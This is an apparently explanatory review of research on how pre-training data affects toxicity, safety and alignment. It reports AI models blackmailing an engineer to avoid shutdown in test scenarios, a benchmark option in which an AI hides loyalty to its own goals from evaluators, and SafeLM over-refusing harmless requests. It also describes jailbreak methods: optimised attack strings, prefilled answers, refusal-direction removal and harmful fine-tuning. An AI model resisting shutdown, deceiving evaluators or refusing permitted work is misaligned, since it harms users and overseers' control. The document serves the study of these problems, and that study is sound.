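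| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output after toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 88% | 50% | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 85% | 42% | 88.9 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71% | 35% | 87.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65% | 30% | 87.3 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 20% | 84.3 |
| Containing a listed word | 79% | 75% | 32% | 87.3 |

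The strictest filter more than halved the chance of toxic output after non-toxic prompts. It also lowered the model's score for recognising toxic text by 4.6 points, with nearly all of the drop on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the drop comes from the change in pre-training data, and fine-tuning did not remove it.

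The smaller differences in recognition are less certain. Longpre's team trained each model only once, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the four test sets. But recognition also fell with stricter filtering on the Pile, so the overall trend is probably real.

Filtering the Pile reduced toxic output much less than filtering C4 did. The strictest filter removed about 40% of the text from both datasets, but with the Pile, toxic output after toxic prompts fell only from 89% to 79%.

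Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering. The strictest filter on C4 lowered the average score by 2.7%, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.7%, although it also removed text. A filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books improved question answering but raised toxic output by up to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since they contain a lot of profanity and sex, and dropping them from the Pile cut toxic output by 6%. But books can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output.

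Longpre and colleagues suggest that, during pre-training, developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text, since later methods can curb toxic output. However, they measured output only before fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether extra toxic text in the pre-training data makes a model's output more toxic after fine-tuning.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

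They expected the toxic text to help because of the way networks store concepts. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. The team measured the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the toxicity and medicine directions have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine, which could make the model's writing about health worse.

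To see how this depends on the data, they trained a toy transformer with only four dimensions on artificial sequences with 12 features. At least two of the features must then have an overlap of 0.43 or more, because the minimum for $N$ features in $M$ dimensions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

Features that were well represented in the training data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Rarer features were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the team added more examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text might represent toxicity with a direction that it also uses for more common concepts.

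For the real models, the researchers trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out its attention steps. Each probe was trained to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the pre-training data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, a method that shifts a model's internal activity while it generates text.

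### The ranking reversed after DPO

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose corpus was 10% 4chan. The scores are Perspective toxicity ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each dataset.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
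| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Before fine-tuning, the model pre-trained with some 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean version. After SFT, it was less toxic than the clean version by under two points on ToxiGen. After DPO, it was less toxic by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit levelled off at 15% 4chan text and shrank at 20%.

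It is not obvious why DPO made so much more difference than SFT. Compared with the base models, DPO lowered the 4chan version's ToxiGen score by 22 points and the clean version's by less than three, although both were trained on the same general-purpose preference data. Perhaps a model that already separates abusive from polite text learns more from the contrast between a better and a worse response. The researchers didn't test this explanation or give error bars for the SFT and DPO results.

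A fair comparison of steering results uses settings with similar losses, because stronger steering reduces toxicity but also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strongest setting, the 4chan version scored 2.63 on ToxiGen and the clean version 19.82, but the 4chan version's loss was also much higher, at 3.23 against 2.88.

| Model and steering | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
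|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, weak | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| C4 only, strong | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan version still has a large advantage. On RealToxicityPrompts, it has a modest advantage with weak steering, but the clean version does slightly better with stronger steering. ToxiGen may favour the 4chan version because the team also used ToxiGen's statements to train the probes, and because a political board presumably discusses the same demographic groups at length.

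The researchers also attacked the models with text strings that an algorithm had optimised to make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, 80% of attacks succeeded on the clean version and 82% on the 4chan version. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean version and 38.5% on the 4chan version, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200. The 4chan version had the higher loss at this steering strength.

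### How far the 4chan result goes

Kenneth Li and colleagues used one small model with little training and one classifier to score its output, so their claim to "give a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text is too strong.

The experiment also only approximates a test of filtering. C4's builders had already removed every page containing a word on their blocklist, so the "clean" corpus had unusually few slurs, and adding 10% from a single abusive forum makes toxic text far more concentrated than it is in an ordinary corpus. A developer who leaves in a few percent of mildly toxic web pages might see no such benefit from removing them.

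4chan posts are also informal conversation, which C4 has less of. Some of the improvement after prompting and DPO could come from the model learning how people reply to each other, abusively or not. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would have tested this.

### Labelling each sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues kept the toxic text but labelled it. They trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with a classifier called Detoxify and put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token. They call this method conditional training.

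In principle, this should produce the same text as filtering out the bad sentences. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that sentence $x$ comes next in the corpus. A model that has learned the labelled corpus perfectly gives a good sentence the probability

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

and a bad sentence zero. These are the frequencies that remain after deleting the bad sentences. But the labelled model has also trained on the bad ones, so it can learn to recognise abuse. It has also seen polite sentences that follow abusive ones, which a strictly filtered corpus rarely contains. That may help with toxic prompts, where Gehman's team found that further training on clean text worked least well.

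Korbak's team compared conditional training with filtering and three other methods. One of them, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each sentence's contribution to the training objective by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $R$ is higher for less toxic text. A perfect learner would then give each sentence a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $p(x)$ is the sentence's probability in the corpus. The ideal model under a KL penalty has the same formula, except that $p(x)$ is the sentence's probability under the starting model.

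Of the five methods, conditional training did best on toxicity and stayed closest to GPT-3's output, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability. Its 4,096 unprompted samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Training on labelled text only after ordinary pre-training, for either 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less.

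Gehman's team had tried toxicity labels on GPT-2 with little success, but they labelled whole documents and used the labels only in continued pre-training. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling longer passages.

In the toxicity experiment, the "human preferences" in the paper's title are scores from a classifier, which was also used to grade the results. The models were also very small. Because the model has learned to write abuse after the "bad" token, anyone who can choose the token can get the model to write abuse.

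Labelling training text for toxicity helps more on some tests than on others. Kenneth Li's team tried two older methods, which attach either a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the text. Both lowered the ToxiGen score to between 19 and 22, compared with 41 for the ordinary clean model. They made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts, where they scored 28 and 30, compared with 31 for the clean model.

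### Rewriting unsafe pages

Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They were concerned with toxicity and other harms, including help with crimes such as fraud and hacking. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, and used it with a second model to rate how dangerous web pages were, from 0 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote unsafe pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, which added 100 billion tokens.

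They turned the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a tag into harmful text during pre-training, and designed a way of generating text that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

Together, the measures cut the success rate of attacks on safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%, and SafeLM did no worse on standard tests of ability. Rewriting takes a lot of computing relative to training a model of this size. Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama took about a quarter as much computing as training SafeLM on 600 billion, by the usual estimates of two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on. The proportion would be smaller if the trained model were larger.

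Rewriting can also lose or distort facts. In one example, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, explains that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child. Its opening leaves out the place, the year and the souvenirs, and it describes people hanging from trees, although the caption doesn't mention trees.

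Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested which parts of safety pretraining matter if someone tampers with the model. They removed the direction for refusals from the internal activations of several versions of the model. Versions with only filtering, or filtering and rewriting, stopped refusing many harmful requests, while those that also had tags or refusal conversations refused more of them. The exact ranking is uncertain because the study used only 50 harmful prompts and reported no error bars.

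### A safety verdict every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that a model trained on a perfectly safe corpus could still give harmful answers by combining harmless facts. They showed this in an artificial world of 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health outcomes. They counted text as safe if it said what a drug does, even when it described a dangerous side effect, and as harmful if it started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug to cause it.

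Researchers removed all the harmful text, pre-trained a small model on the rest, and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests. When they wrote the start of its answer, the model still gave the harmful information in 31% of cases. After further fine-tuning on harmless questions, it did so in 43%. The model could put harmless facts to harmful use. For example, if it had learned that a drug causes heart failure, it could name that drug when asked how to cause heart failure. This is also a problem for attempts to filter out dangerous technical knowledge.

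Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Much of that drop was inevitable because the test included questions about dangerous side effects, which the model could no longer have learned about.

Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, adds a verdict after about every 100 words of the corpus. A small classifier labels the preceding passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. The end-of-document token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The fine-tuning examples include the same kind of verdicts. Running the classifier over the corpus takes about 12% as much computing as training the main model, by the same estimates as before.

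The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests under two attacks. One adds an optimised string to the request, and the other supplies the first 20 characters of a compliant answer.

| Verdicts added in | Optimised string | Answer started for the model |
|---|---|---|
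| Neither stage | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pre-training only | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts to the fine-tuning data produced most of the improvement. Adding them to the pre-training data as well cut the remaining failures by more than half. Adding them only to the pre-training data didn't help and may have done harm, although before any fine-tuning it had reduced the success rate of a simpler test from 9.9% to 2.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which contained no verdicts, apparently trained the model to stop making them.

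Including verdicts in both pre-training and fine-tuning also made the model better at recognising unsafe responses. It caught 91% of them, compared with 80% when the verdicts appeared only in fine-tuning, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

Jinhan Li and colleagues also simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. The model's failure rate was 7% when they mixed in some of the original fine-tuning examples and made the model start each answer with a verdict, and 79.5% without those two measures. Both measures require the developer to control the fine-tuning, so the method offers little protection once the model's parameters are public.

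### How much of the conflict comes from the measure

Longpre's and Kenneth Li's results mostly agree, though they appear to conflict. In both studies, more toxic text in the pre-training data made the base model's output more toxic and made the model better at recognising toxicity. The models' ranking by output toxicity changed only when Li's team measured output after prompting, steering or fine-tuning, and Longpre's team did not take that measurement.

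Korbak's results are harder to reconcile with Li's. Korbak's team found that a model that first learned to write toxic text and was then trained to avoid it stayed more toxic than one trained with labels from the start, whereas Li's most toxic base models responded best to DPO. But the later training in Korbak's experiment was further next-token prediction on labelled text, and DPO may work better than that. The two teams also used different classifiers and prompts, and neither applied DPO to a model trained with sentence labels.

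SafeLM's 8.4% attack success rate is also much lower than the rate Jinhan Li's team found, mainly because the team used a stronger attack. After they fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. When they simply asked for harmful help, SafeLM, their own model and an ordinary model with safety fine-tuning all refused nearly every time.

SafeLM also sometimes refused harmless requests, including one for a Shakespearean travel itinerary and another for a nappy advertisement. It followed precise instructions 13% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, but the two models also differed in their fine-tuning data.

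A model can politely explain how to commit fraud, so these safety tests don't measure toxicity and can't settle whether filtering makes a fine-tuned assistant less abusive. They also don't show that developers must remove bad text before adding good examples. *Safety Pretraining* did both, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added text about well-behaved AI systems, reports no obvious need to filter the rest of the corpus.

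The most direct test would be to give Longpre's filtered and unfiltered models the same SFT and DPO, then compare the toxicity of their output using several classifiers. Kenneth Li's experiment is the closest to this test, and it suggests that the filtered models could stop being less toxic than the unfiltered ones after SFT and DPO.

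## Does writing about AI change how AI assistants behave?

Text about AI could influence an assistant's behaviour because it describes how systems like the assistant behave. This influence would be less direct than imitation, by which a model trained on abuse can write abuse. Pre-training corpora contain stories about the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as well as research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers and news reports about systems that did. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, and where that training doesn't specify what to do, the model may behave like the AIs described in its pre-training data.

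Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this idea self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. An AI is misaligned if it works against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by deceiving them, seeking power or resisting shutdown. If the hypothesis is right, publishing warnings about such behaviour makes it slightly more likely. The idea builds on older essays, including one from 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, which treated language models as simulators of the characters in their text. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

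### From description to behaviour

The hypothesis requires models to turn statements about AI into behaviour without any examples to copy. Berglund and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible by training a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no German responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. Hua and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it could infer that someone was evaluating it.

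*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites both experiments in support of a broader account of how assistants work. Predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, so pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the behaviour users see.

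A little probability theory makes the account more precise. If $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is a character who might be replying, the probability of response $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model can play only two characters, a loyal AI that takes a harmful option 5% of the time and a scheming AI that takes it 85% of the time. If the corpus makes them equally likely, the model takes the harmful option 45% of the time. If extra text about loyal AIs cuts the probability of the scheming AI to 5%, the rate falls to 9%.

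Training on a response then favours the characters who would have been likely to give it:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

A loyal AI and a scheming one would both explain photosynthesis politely, so any number of polite explanations would leave the odds between them unchanged. An example in which an AI reports its own mistake would shift the odds. On this account, the pre-training corpus still influences an assistant in situations that post-training didn't cover. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, but Marks and colleagues describe post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is.

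In their most vivid example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from the pre-training data. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the example is evidence of where the goal's content came from, but not evidence that Claude has hidden goals.

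Studies of models' internal activity also fit the account. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that drives misbehaviour after certain kinds of fine-tuning and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the direction associated with being an assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Still, Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model could pursue goals that don't belong to any character it simulates.

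### Four corpora and identical fine-tuning

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens during mid-training. Their training corpora differed in what they contained about AI.

The unfiltered corpus kept DCLM's documents about AI. For the filtered corpus, the team removed documents with terms such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pre-training data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The last two corpora were unfiltered but had about 1% of extra text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AIs choose badly in the text added to one corpus and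 well in the text added to the other. Other language models wrote all of the added documents.

To test the models, the team used 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions that did not come from the textbook, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations, in forms ranging from news articles to science fiction. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

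All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's recipe, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Each base model received a prompt saying it was an AI, and each post-trained model received a system prompt, or standing instruction, describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

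| Corpus | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with documents | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between the model trained with these documents and the unfiltered model from 36 points to 25.

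Adding good examples also did much more than removing discussion of AI. Doing both lowered the rate only a little further, to 4% for the base model and 7% after post-training. The team suspects that the filtered model did worse because it had trained on very little text about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The documents about aligned AIs often describe the tempting option and explain why the AI rejects it. If these results hold for larger models, developers can offset gloomy writing about AI without anyone having to stop publishing it.

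### Did the misaligned stories help?

The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs had the worst score before post-training. But after post-training, it chose the misaligned option 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The paper suggests that the stories, like the 4chan text, may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to suppress.

Some of the paper's other results make this less convincing. The model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, before post-training began, although the share of misaligned stories in the text stayed the same. Mid-training also introduced multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop may come from the model learning the test's format. When the team added misaligned stories only near the end of training, the models were still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training.

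Perhaps a model benefits only if it trains on a lot of such text, well before post-training. The result could also be a fluke, since the researchers trained only one model on each corpus. They say they have no clear explanation.

### Adding the documents late

To test whether timing mattered, Tice's team added the documents only at the end of the unfiltered model's training. One version had 500 million tokens of documents in mid-training. The other left mid-training unchanged, then added 1 billion tokens of continued pre-training, half of them from the documents. Both versions trained on about a tenth as much text about AI choices as the models that had it throughout training. The next table gives the misalignment rates on the questions with documents, this time without a system prompt after post-training.

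| When the documents came | Aligned AIs, base model | Aligned AIs, after post-training | Misaligned AIs, base model | Misaligned AIs, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Mid-training only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Continued pre-training at the end | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Documents that came later in training changed the base model more. Post-training then reversed part of the change. For example, the model that trained on aligned documents last went from 1% to 15%. The team attributes the reversal to the safety examples in Olmo 3's recipe, which mostly concern toxicity and dangerous requests from users and have little to do with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

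Even so, late training kept most of the benefit. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" system prompt, the model that trained on aligned documents only at the end matched the one that had them throughout, at 9%. Late training is also more practical for developers, because adding a billion tokens to an existing base model costs a tiny fraction of what a new one would. The documents cost about $500 per billion tokens.

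### Side effects and limits

The aligned documents slightly lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests. Across seven benchmarks, the average after post-training was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with them added late. The model with aligned documents throughout lost the most on ARC-Easy, which tests school science, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense, dropping 11 points on each. The model with misaligned documents throughout lost 12 points on PIQA, so the moral content of the documents is probably not the cause. DCLM's builders had tuned their corpus using some of these tests, so adding any kind of text could have lowered the scores. Scores also vary from one training run to another.

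Training with aligned documents had little effect on the model's general personality. On a questionnaire, the base model trained with these documents scored lower than the unfiltered model for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences. The model seems to have learned from the documents how AIs act in a particular kind of dilemma, without becoming nicer overall.

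They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on harmful advice about medicine, investments or extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the corpora gave consistently better results. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model with aligned documents was asked what it would do as ruler of the world and recommended "absolute censorship".

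The persona account can explain why a better starting point didn't help. If a scheming AI is ten times as likely as a loyal one to give a piece of harmful advice, two such examples would raise the probability that the assistant is a schemer from 5% to 84%. After a few more, the starting point would hardly matter.

By contrast, the finished models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same after the team fine-tuned them on another 728 million tokens of harmless Python code and multiple-choice questions. The persona account also predicts this, because loyal and scheming AIs can write the same Python.

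### Problems with the test

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time. The unfiltered model picked it 45% of the time, and it also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. The team averaged over both orders to cancel this tendency, but a model that often ignores the content of the options will still score near 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's apparent misalignment may therefore be guessing. Guessing can't explain the 74% after late training on misaligned stories, or the 9% and below with aligned ones. The evidence that added text changes the answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned.

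Another weakness of the filtering result is that the filter also removed many documents that don't portray AI badly, because the team designed it to miss as little as possible. One was a podcast transcript that mixed a discussion of conflict between species with an advertisement for a course on professional networking. The filtered model lost neutral and favourable writing about AI too, so we can't conclude from its lower score that negative portrayals were to blame.

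The added documents also closely resemble the test. The held-out questions rule out simple memorisation, but the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same style and on similar topics. A model could do well on both by learning that an AI in such a dilemma picks the cautious option. A further experiment strengthens this worry. The researchers added stories not based on the test scenarios, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these had much less effect, even with more tokens than the late versions used. The team suggests that stories spend many tokens on plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

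Each full run cost about $35,000, so the team did not repeat any. The standard errors, mostly one or two points, measure how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt, not how much a second model trained on the same corpus would differ. This is a minor concern for the drop from 45% to 9%, which also appeared in the late versions, but a bigger one for the rise from 45% to 51%.

The questions are also easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to choose as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear intended answers, but also means a capable model can work out what the test measures. The questions are multiple choice, and picking an answer is very different from deceiving a developer over days of work.

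Finally, the post-training was lighter than at a leading company and included no reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters never trained on the team's documents, yet it chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time with the same system prompt. Olmo 3's rate was 13%. Both models trained on far more text than Tice's. The unfiltered model's 34% may therefore be unusually high for its size. If so, aligned documents would have less room to improve a better-trained model.

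### Concern for animals faded quickly

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used a similar method to teach a value that ordinary post-training largely ignores. They generated about 3,000 documents that present animal welfare as a normal part of competent decision-making and link it to helpful, honest and harmless AI. None of the documents included an instruction to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on questions about animals with compassionate answers.

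On a test of 26 open-ended questions, the model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The first model also showed more compassion for humans. But it trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens, while the other trained on only 0.19 million because its training used only the answers. The differences in behaviour could therefore come from the format, the amount of text, or both. Another weakness is that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the responses.

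The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions and responses. This is a problem for the simplest version of the persona account, because examples that have nothing to do with animals should not change the odds of a kind character relative to an indifferent one. The result also contrasts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where a much larger amount of unrelated training barely affected the models.

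The most likely reason is the scale of the original training. Tice's late versions trained on about 100 times as many relevant tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model, and the full versions on about 1,000 times as many. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of added parameters, not the whole network. The tests differed too. Tice's models were trained on multiple-choice questions during the extra fine-tuning and then tested in the same format, whereas instruction-tuning may change a model's open-ended answers more.

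### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Anthropic has come closest to replicating this on larger models, though it used continued pre-training rather than building new corpora from scratch. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took drastic action in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail scenario the model reads emails and uses tools on its own. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what its pre-training corpus suggested an AI would do next.

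One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This would make sense if post-training had linked good behaviour to the character called Claude and had less effect on how the model predicts other AIs will behave.

The team then tried to change those expectations by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar tests. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misbehaviour.

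Fiction worked for Anthropic, although it had mostly failed for Tice's team. Tice suggested that a 6.9-billion-parameter model was too weak to generalise from stories, which may explain the difference, since Claude models are much more capable. Anthropic's stories also describe the AI's reasons and inner life, and some show it setting boundaries or coping with criticism. The researchers don't know whether these details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

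Kutasov's team also ran reinforcement learning, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not include. They prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with the constitutional documents and some without, and trained them all on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with the documents stayed ahead on the team's alignment tests. This is good evidence that the effect can last through at least some reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't include tasks that reward cheating, and the team does not expect the documents to prevent a model from learning to cheat on them.

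The experiments don't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail, although Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported them as an explanation of it. Anthropic didn't retrain Claude on a corpus without science fiction, and good stories could improve a model whether or not bad stories had harmed it.

Post-training could also fill the gap. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. Pre-training text may therefore not be the most efficient way to change how a model acts in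 these scenarios.

Training on cases that resembled the tests was less reliable. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, but improvement on the tests didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had relied on the broader methods.

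Anthropic has applied those methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but generalisation remains a problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and two others also proposed the persona selection model, which predicts that a change to the Assistant's character should affect its behaviour in many situations at once.

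## Do political leanings and other biases survive fine-tuning?

Developers aim most post-training at helpfulness, reasoning and safety, and little of the data is about political topics such as tax or immigration. Only 2% to 3% of the documents in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data lean politically left or right, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). A model might therefore largely keep the political leaning of its pre-training corpus. Some experiments support this, but in several model families a clear leaning appears only after fine-tuning.

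### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, varied the political text used in pre-training and kept the fine-tuning the same. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from Reddit, making six corpora of similar size, and removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then continued pre-training GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each corpus. RoBERTa is a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words, and researchers mostly use it as a starting point for classifiers.

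The team measured the models' political leanings with the Political Compass Test. Responses to its 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", produce an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). For RoBERTa, the team compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree" filling the gap in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with it.

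The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. Training RoBERTa on more partisan text for more passes did not push it to the extremes.

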